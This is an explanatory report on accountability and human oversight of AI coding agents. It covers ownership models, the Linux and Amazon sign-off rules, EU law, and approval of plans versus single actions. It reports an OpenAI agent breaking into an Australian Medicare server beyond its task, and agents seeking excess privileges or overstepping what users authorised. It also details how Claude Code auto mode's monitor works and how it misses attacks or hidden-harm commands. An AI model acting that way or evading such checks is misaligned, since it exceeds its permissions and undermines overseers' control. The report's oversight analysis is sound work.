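Suppose a customer cancels a scheduled payment at 11.30 in the evening, and it goes out anyway. The nightly job uses the server's clock, on which it is already past midnight. The team could have assigned ownership in any of four ways:

| Owner | Who that is in the midnight case | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gave the goal | The engineer who wrote "until midnight" | Knows what customers should get, across the whole feature | May not know the code, and may be on another project by the time it fails |
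| Whoever merged the change | The engineer who approved the merge, or nobody if a reviewer agent's verdict settled it | Easy to find in the records, and could have stopped the change | Saw one pull request at a time |
| The owner of the affected component | The engineer who looks after the nightly job | Knows the code and stays with it after release | Faults between components have two owners or none |
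| The person on duty | Whoever is on duty that night | Can act at once | Usually had no part in the decisions that caused the fault |

The person on duty should be able to stop the job without asking anyone, but is a poor choice to answer for its failure. Naming whoever merged the change is most likely to recreate the crumple zone, since that person may have spent only two minutes looking at a tenth of the feature. That choice is tempting because the records already contain the person's name.

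Ownership by component suits code that has to work for years, and teams already have tools for it. On GitHub, a team can list the owners of each part of the code in a file and require their approval before a merge. But this kind of ownership fails when the fault lies in how components interact. In the midnight case, the owner of the customer's screen can truthfully report that it shows the right deadline in her time zone, and the owner of the nightly job can report that it runs at midnight as specified. Both components pass their tests, and the customer still loses her money. A hierarchy makes such faults more likely because each worker sees only its own task.

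A sensible arrangement for the invented team combines these. The engineer who approves a feature's plan owns the whole feature, including the connections between its components, until 30 days after its release. She then hands it over in writing to the component owners. Each component owner also answers for pull requests that merge on a reviewer agent's verdict. She must therefore be able to change that agent's instructions or require a person's approval, because otherwise she would be answering for decisions made under somebody else's rules.

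The arrangement is failing if incident meetings open with an argument over whose fault it was, or if an owner's name stays in the file after she leaves the company.

### What Linux and Amazon actually require

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, agreed at the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). They put the rule in writing with Linux 7.0.

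A Linux kernel contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify its origin and their right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line and requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug should also write and test a fix, and must state plainly what it could not test, but it may never send anything itself.

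Contributors also disclose AI use in a separate "Assisted-by" line. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed in July that this line stop naming the model, because the name gave software companies free advertising and developers almost no information. His change shows how the project spreads responsibility, since it has his sign-off, the names of three reviewers, and the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who took it into the documentation.

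The kernel's rule works better than the invented company's because contributors decide how much to submit. Someone who can properly read three patches a week can send three. Its weak point is enforcement, since a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the code. According to It's FOSS, the developer who drafted the rule did not commit to enforcing it.

A commercial counterpart seemed to appear in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

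The leaked documents are harder to reconcile with the second part of that reply. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times' finding that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of affected systems at roughly 335.

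Amazon could add friction to changes in critical systems without any rule about AI, so these reports don't establish that it required the senior sign-off it denies. Sorting changes by the system they touch is also better than sorting them by whether AI was used. A faulty change to payments does the same harm whoever wrote it, and engineers would have an incentive to hide their use of AI if disclosing it meant a longer wait.

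Amazon confirms one new approval rule, which requires peer review for production access in its cloud division. The rule followed an interruption to a cost-tracking service in December 2025. The Financial Times blamed AI for the interruption, while Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls.

Amazon also used the phrase "user error" for the one retail outage that involved AI. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon concedes that its systems let the error have a broader impact than they should have. The engineer was the last person to touch the change, but whoever maintained the wiki and whoever set the limits on how far one change could spread had at least as much control over the outcome. A company with named owners for the wiki and the limits would have had better people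 than the engineer to ask about the outage.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are close to the conditions for real ownership, if "support" includes enough time.

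Neither duty applies yet. EU legislators had set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Most coding agents will remain outside these duties even then. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list that includes uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Writing software is not on the list, but the purpose of the software that agents write may be. If the payments company had its agents build a system to score consumers' creditworthiness, the finished system would need oversight under Article 14, although the agents that wrote it would not. An orchestrator that assigned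 tasks to human employees based on their individual behaviour could also count as high-risk, because the list includes some systems for managing workers.

The EU's revised product liability directive will probably matter to more software teams. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

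A company that sells defective software therefore can't escape liability by showing that an agent wrote it or that a conscientious engineer approved it. The engineer's sign-off matters mostly inside the firm. It is less clear whether the vendor of the coding agent would share the liability, since customers receive the code but not the agent.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A customer whose rent payment is sent twice would probably have to rely on her contract and on payments law instead.

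### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows how far removed the person who answers for an action can be from the agent that carries it out. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to reach non-public data at one Australian health body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

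OpenAI later explained that the model, without an account or password, had sent instructions through the public reporting page and made the server carry them out. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI learned of this only in August, during a review of past training that followed its agents' attack on the technology firm Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an e-mail to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the e-mail was sent.

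Zimmermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express Australia's "extreme concern". But Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised in his place.

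Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Taking a few days to establish the facts would have been defensible, but four weeks was too long because the weakness was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, and only the agency could fix it. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail.

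None of the four ways of choosing an owner works well here. Whoever gave the goal had asked for harmless research, the affected component belonged to a foreign government, nobody had merged anything, and anyone on duty that night evidently did not notice. It was reasonable for a senior executive to answer in public, since he could commit the company to changes that no engineer could promise. But he answered in October, and a named owner with a duty to warn outsiders could have acted in August.

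Australian law did not require OpenAI to warn anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

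Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose findings it did not publish. The government plans mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a regulator that can impose penalties, and it is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

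The invented payments company shouldn't wait for a law of this kind. Its workers can reach the systems of several banks, so it should keep a current security contact for each bank and name one engineer to warn a bank if an agent gets into something it shouldn't. She should give that warning within perhaps 24 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, even if the facts are incomplete.

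## Approving plans and approving single actions

The engineer who owns the scheduled-payments feature can stop a mistake before there is any code to review, either by rejecting the orchestrator's plan before the workers start or by refusing single actions as they work. Approving single actions is far more expensive than approving plans. If the invented team's engineers spend 15 seconds on each of the day's 1,200 permission requests, they use 300 of their 480 minutes, which costs $500 at $100 an hour. Reading six plans for 15 minutes each takes 90 minutes and costs $150. A team that did both would have 90 minutes left for 60 pull requests and three releases, or less than a minute and a half for each.

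### What a person can see at each checkpoint

A plan shows how the orchestrator has understood the request and how it will divide the work. An engineer reading it can find a misunderstood goal, a missing task or a design that conflicts with the existing code. If the plan wrongly has the nightly job use midnight in the server's time zone, she can fix it by correcting one sentence, whereas the same correction after the merge could affect ten pull requests.

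*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. The worker makes that error after the plan is approved. For example, the plan might correctly require rehearsing a migration on a copy of the database, but a worker might then type the name of the live database.

A permission request would show that name, so an engineer who read it carefully could stop the command. But the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information.

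Sometimes actions are dangerous only in combination. One worker copies customer records into a shared folder to test the cancellation screen, and another uploads the folder to an outside service so that a colleague can see the design. Each request might look acceptable on its own, especially if different engineers review them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

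Tools also tend to give people the least information in the approval requests they make most often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of current agents and finds that plans and file edits have the richest displays, while the most common request shows a raw command on a single line.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

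People probably read plans more critically, but the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that the rejections were right. Most permission requests are for harmless commands, so a user with perfect judgment would also approve nearly all of them. But a plan is a draft, and a user who wants to change one detail can choose "No, keep planning", so some of the 39 per cent may be small corrections to good plans. Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones.

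Many users have also turned off some or all of the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because such a program can run shell commands itself. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

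*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. It suggests that each request should show whether the user could undo the action. That would help an engineer who has received a hundred requests, and has time to read only ten properly, decide which ones to read.

### One dangerous command among many

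Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

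The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so their catch rate, the share of dangerous items a checker stops, was 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed level.

Auto mode caught nearly everything the testers caught, and much more. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. If testers had also reviewed every command auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

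These numbers may not apply directly to a working team. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing at stake, whereas an engineer who might erase her own company's records would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also reports no false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that a checker stops) for either side of the experiment, and a checker can catch a great deal by blocking too much.

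The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with reviewer fatigue, and Turan models the same effect, in which more requests can worsen oversight. Alternatively, the testers who had answered 50 requests may have been the fastest to click from the start, or they may have realised that nothing in the environment mattered.

But developers report similar habits on their own projects. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewer is also careful with permission requests.

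Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, less often approved destructive commands, changes to production settings, or access to secrets and personal data without close review. These findings are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't establish that teaching people to read diffs would make them more careful.

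Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with its experiment. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm each contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work, but users chose their own mode, and some leave auto mode when the work is dangerous. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, since busier developers may be more likely to adopt it.

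Suppose, as a rough figure, that one in 1,000 of the invented team's actions is dangerous, or 24 over 20 working days. At the study's catch rates, the engineers would spend 100 hours to stop about three of them, and an automated approver would stop about 21.

Fifteen seconds of an engineer's time costs 42 cents. By the cost rule, asking her about every action pays only if the average dangerous action would cost more than about $3,000. If an automated approver has already checked the action, her review adds so little that the threshold rises to about $73,000. That figure is very approximate because it rests on the six commands that only testers caught. Most of the 1,200 actions could never do that much damage, but a production migration could do $200,000 worth. She should also spend half an hour on the migration, not 15 seconds.

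### How the automated approver decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the design as it stood in March 2026. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. **Safe-action list.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the later steps.
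2. **Edits inside the project.** These go ahead too, because version control records them and a person can review them afterwards.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of another agent, goes to a model that answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter blocks an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

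The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. Anthropic accepts that the model therefore lacks some useful information. For example, it can't tell whether an agent looked up a job's number or invented it.

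The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. Adding the slower check cut this false alarm rate to 0.4 per cent. At these rates, the invented team's 1,200 daily actions would lead to about 102 needless blocks a day with the filter alone and about 5 with both, or somewhat more if its actions are riskier than Anthropic's sample.

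The slower check also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter missed 6.6 per cent of them, and the two steps together missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

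In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user had asked an agent to clean up a pull request, and the approver took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes. The approver can be very useful when it judges permission correctly. An agent at Anthropic needed read-only access to billing data but tried to take a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it because the role far exceeded the request.

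Anthropic has since strengthened the approver with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught.

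Another test that Anthropic commissioned provides less evidence about the approver. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves prevented nearly all the hijackings.

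When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. This stops the agent from trying variations until one gets through. The protection is weaker for unattended agents. In the March design, their runs ended at either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, unless the team has set up somewhere to send the request. A team with 30 unattended workers should therefore create its own alarm for repeated blocks.

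Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A study in which people missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands gives some reason to doubt this advice. But an engineer who deliberately stops to review one migration probably reads it more carefully than someone reviewing her fiftieth request of the day, although the study didn't test this.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. Engineers at two other customers keep control of what agents send to their colleagues. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so their experience shows only that the division is workable.

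### Commands whose text hides the harm

A careful engineer and a good automated approver will both fail if a command doesn't show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's) illustrates this with the command `make clean && make`. A separate file defines what "clean" does, so the same command can delete temporary files and rebuild the program in one project, and delete the source code and its history in another.

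The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With no approval step, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 per cent with auto mode. Auto mode's classifier was an OpenAI model in this test, and the agent wasn't Anthropic's either, so the result applies to the design rather than the product as sold.

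Reading the text more strictly would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers' own approver judged the tasks from the conversation alone, it let less harm through but also blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses the command, Caper reverses it. Caper reduced harm to 7.8 per cent and blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe twins.

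One of the tasks closely resembles the invented team's most dangerous action. An agent ran a database migration that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command.

The researchers tested their own system, partly on tasks they had designed, and ran each task once. On an existing set of tasks by other researchers, the gap was narrower, with harm in 6.7 per cent of tasks under Caper and 14.8 per cent under auto mode. Caper also can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a payment. Within those limits, the lesson applies to human approval too. An engineer who has to approve a migration should receive the results of a rehearsal, such as each table's row count before and after, because she could learn very little from the command alone.

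### When an agent gives the instructions

Approval is harder still when the work passes through an orchestrator. A worker receives its task as though a user had typed it, and an approver monitoring the worker reads the task the same way. Suppose the engineer asks only for scheduled payments. The orchestrator decides that an old table of recurring payments is in the way and tells a worker to delete it. The approver finds that the deletion matches the worker's instructions, so it looks authorised even though no person asked for it.

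Auto mode addresses this with checks at three points. Before the worker starts, the approver examines the task the orchestrator wants to delegate and can refuse it. The approver can still recognise the deletion as the orchestrator's own idea at this stage. While the worker runs, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the orchestrator's actions, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission setting in the worker's own configuration. When the worker finishes, the approver reviews its actions and final report, because a planted instruction in a file or web page could have hijacked the worker partway through. The approver also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

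If the check on return finds something wrong, the approver adds a security warning to the report, which still goes to the orchestrator, another agent. By then the worker has already acted. A team that wants a person to read these warnings has to forward them itself.

The check on the way down has a different weakness because it depends on judging what the user agreed to. The approver misjudged this in most of the March misses Anthropic examined. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives an error rate for the checks between agents.

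More layers probably make this worse. If the orchestrator instructs a planning agent, which then instructs a worker, the second check may compare the worker's task with the orchestrator's words instead of the engineer's. Each instruction can be a reasonable reading of the one above it, even if the last has little to do with the engineer's request. The invented team can reduce this risk by attaching the original request, word for word, to every task.

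The user's limits also need to apply at every level of the hierarchy. If a user tells Claude not to deploy anything until she has reviewed it, auto mode will block a deployment. But the approver rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings stays in force after condensing and applies in every permission mode. A limit such as "Workers must not write to the live database" should therefore be a deny rule, even if the engineer has already stated it clearly to the orchestrator.

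Approving a plan can also give an agent more authority than the engineer intended. In Claude Code, one option at the end of planning both approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. An engineer who chooses it may have thought hard about the design without considering who will approve the actions. A developer who writes at techtrenches.dev made a standing rule that his agent must ask before committing and pushing code, even if "commit and push" is a step in the approved plan, after an agent twice did so without his review.

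### What developers do before an agent starts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers experienced with agents for about an hour each and found four kinds of supervision work. Developers configure the agent and plan with it before it begins. Later, they watch it run and review its output, though the participants rarely watched it run.

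Some developers configured the agent by setting how much it could do alone, banning particular libraries, listing things it must never delete, and maintaining a file that explains the project. One developer called this file the most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did, partly because they relied on instructions for the current task and seldom wrote permanent ones. One used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too.

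During planning, developers questioned the agent's proposals, such as using two classes where one might do, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent kept misunderstanding, some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves for it to start from. Developers put this effort into planning to save time later, because a design is easier to change than code.

The hardest part was knowing how much to specify. One developer described asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent wrote code for exactly that journey, but he wanted a general way to add stops of any length, which a human colleague would probably have guessed. Developers couldn't always tell in advance which details an agent would need, or when explaining them would take longer than doing the work.

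When they reviewed the result, at least five participants assumed that if the plan looked good, the agent had followed it and the code was good too. One said that he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This shortcut is risky in a hierarchy, because any one of 30 workers could depart from the plan. Somebody still has to check what the workers did, because an approved plan is only evidence of what the engineer wanted.

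Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may watch them more, or may know even less about what happened. The interviews don't show whether any of this work prevents faults.

The developer at techtrenches.dev describes one plan review in more detail. His agent plans in a mode where it can edit only the plan. Two or three other agents first explore the existing code. Two reviewer agents then look for flaws in the plan, one in architecture and security and the other in adherence to the project's conventions. For a redesign of a chat feature, the first round found eight problems, including a width change that would have affected every user. A fresh second round found four more.

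That made 12 faults found before any code existed, and then he read the plan himself. He writes that something is usually still missing at that point. He still counted 32 corrections across 17 pull requests once implementation had begun. This is one developer's account of his own method, with no comparison, so we can't tell how many faults would have surfaced later anyway. Still, it suggests a sensible order for the invented team, in which reviewer agents remove the routine faults first and the engineer spends her 15 minutes on what they missed.

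*AI Agent Development Workflow from Brief to Pull Request* (Conroy-Jones, 2026), a consultant's description of his own process, goes further. It requires a person at only one point, to review the plan after a separate agent has audited it. A payments company would be unwise to copy this, since reviewing the plan can't catch a worker agent entering the wrong database name.

### What a plan must contain

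An engineer can approve or reject a plan that says only "add scheduled payments, with tests", but she can't really judge it. The table below lists what the hypothetical team's orchestrator should show her.

| Part of the plan | For scheduled payments | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The original request, and what is out of scope | No payment goes out twice; customers can cancel until midnight of the day before; recurring payments stay as they are | Work that nobody asked for |
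| Open choices, with a proposed answer to each | Whose midnight counts? Proposed: the customer's | A guess presented as a fact |
| Changes to each file and system | A new database field, a nightly job, a cancellation screen | A missing task, or a clash with existing code |
| Order of the work | The database field first, then the job and the screen | Workers building on something that doesn't exist yet |
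| Actions that are hard to undo | One production migration, which an engineer approves separately after a rehearsal | A dangerous step inside a routine task |
| Proof for each requirement | Run the job twice and confirm one payment; cancel at 11.30 in the evening in three time zones | Code that passes its tests and still fails the customer |
| When a worker must stop and ask | It needs a file outside the list, or wants to change a test | Gradual departure from the plan |

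The open choices matter most, because nobody else in the hierarchy can settle them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent reviews a plan for ambiguity before carrying it out. If it finds an unresolved choice with real consequences, it must ask before starting any work that depends on the answer. In the payments example, the workers could build the database field before the engineer settles the question about midnight, but they would have to wait for the answer before building the nightly job.

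A clear layout alone won't make her judgment reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operated a computer to answer questions. When the display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An engineer might likewise feel surer about a tidy plan without understanding it any better. She could guard against this by writing down two or three ways the feature might hurt a customer before she opens the plan, then checking the plan for each one.

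The plan also has to be short enough to read. If reading it takes much longer than 15 minutes, the orchestrator should split the feature. The team can tell that plan approval is failing if engineers approve every plan within a minute or two, if basic questions about the goal keep coming up in pull requests, or if workers repeatedly change files outside the plan's list. A simple script can catch these changes by comparing the changed files with the list before each merge.

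## When agents call a person, and how many calls a person can answer

A plan covers only the choices someone noticed while writing it. On the invented team, a worker might discover halfway through writing the nightly job that the request doesn't cover a customer who has too little money in her account on the day a payment is due. The job could cancel the payment or try again the next morning, and the worker can't tell from the code which the company wants.

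Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how many such gaps an agent can find in advance. They removed information from database tasks and let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put questions to a simulated person. The model asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description. So an engineer who answers every question at the planning stage should still expect calls once the workers start, and the team has to decide what triggers them.

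### What triggers a call

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule that stops the work whenever a listed event occurs. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes declaring such checkpoints in a specification of the whole system before it runs. The surrounding software then enforces them, so stopping doesn't depend on an agent's self-restraint. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a setting of this kind, which pauses the session for approval every time an agent tries to use a particular tool. The invented team's rule for production migrations works the same way. But a team can't write a rule for a question it hasn't thought of, and the worker with the short account could guess without breaking any of the team's rules.

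The agent's own uncertainty can catch questions like that one, if the agent notices it is uncertain. Trinh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built 300 tasks with an average of 3.8 gaps each. Some requirements were missing, some were ambiguous and some contradicted each other. The researchers scored the agents on two measures:

- Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about.
- Precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap.

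They combined the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has 80 per cent recall and 8 per cent precision, so it scores 14.5 per cent.

On the software tasks, four leading models asked about roughly 24 to 36 per cent of the gaps in the information, and 26 to 57 per cent of their questions were relevant. They solved 67 to 85 per cent of these tasks within three attempts when they were given the missing information, and 1 to 9 per cent when they had to ask for it.

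The size of that fall partly reflects the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The simulated person also answered "irrelevant question" to anything outside a fixed list, even when a colleague might have said something useful. The models date from early 2026, and training a smaller model on its questions improved them, so newer models may ask better ones. OpenAI's models failed by rarely asking, while Google's asked many poorly aimed questions on the database tasks. A team that switches models should therefore expect the number of calls to change even if the work stays the same.

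Disagreement between agents can trigger a call even if none of them recognises its own uncertainty. If one of the invented team's reviewer agents passes a pull request and the other objects, the orchestrator can send it to an engineer. But two copies of the same model tend to miss the same faults, and then they agree. In Messy Progress' *Teach Your Agents to Manage Up*, a developer recommends giving a reviewer agent a separate context and preferably a model from a different family. This trigger can also produce many calls. If the two reviewers disagreed on one pull request in ten, the team would get six calls a day from disagreements alone, so the orchestrator should probably call a person only when a reviewer rates its objection as serious.

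Repeated failure is easier to detect than uncertainty, but agents respond to it badly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the environment around them, for example by making the source folder read-only. Agents had 80 steps and could stop at any time by submitting the work as unverified. When only outside help could remove the blocker, agents had seen enough to know this after seven or eight steps on average. They then took about 39 more actions, and 34 per cent of runs used all 80 steps.

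The researchers then gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7 per cent, and the number of further actions fell to about 17. Some models rarely used the tool. A small Qwen model called for help in only a fifth of these runs, so the researchers added a monitor outside the agent. The monitor recognised patterns of failure in the tool output and reminded the agent to consider what work remained possible. On a new set of tasks, it raised this model's accepted calls from 16 to 43 per cent. A script removed the blocker after each accepted call, and completed repairs rose from 8 to 22 per cent.

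The tool also led to some unnecessary calls. In ten runs, agents gave up without getting anything done because of a fault that would have cleared on the third attempt. The invented team's own software could count failures and make a worker call a person after three attempts at the same step had produced no new information. The software would keep the count because the workers that most need this rule are the least likely to apply it themselves.

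### Why Claude Code stops, and why users interrupt it

Anthropic has looked at what triggers stops in ordinary use. It took 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users, and had Claude group the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
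| To get test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it has some sense of when a task is too hard for it. But frequent stops may not come at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones. The largest group of interruptions also suggests that it misses some, because in those cases the user knew something that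 Claude needed but had not asked for. Most of the data come from sessions in late 2025 and early 2026 in which one person worked with one agent, so the shares could be quite different in a hierarchy.

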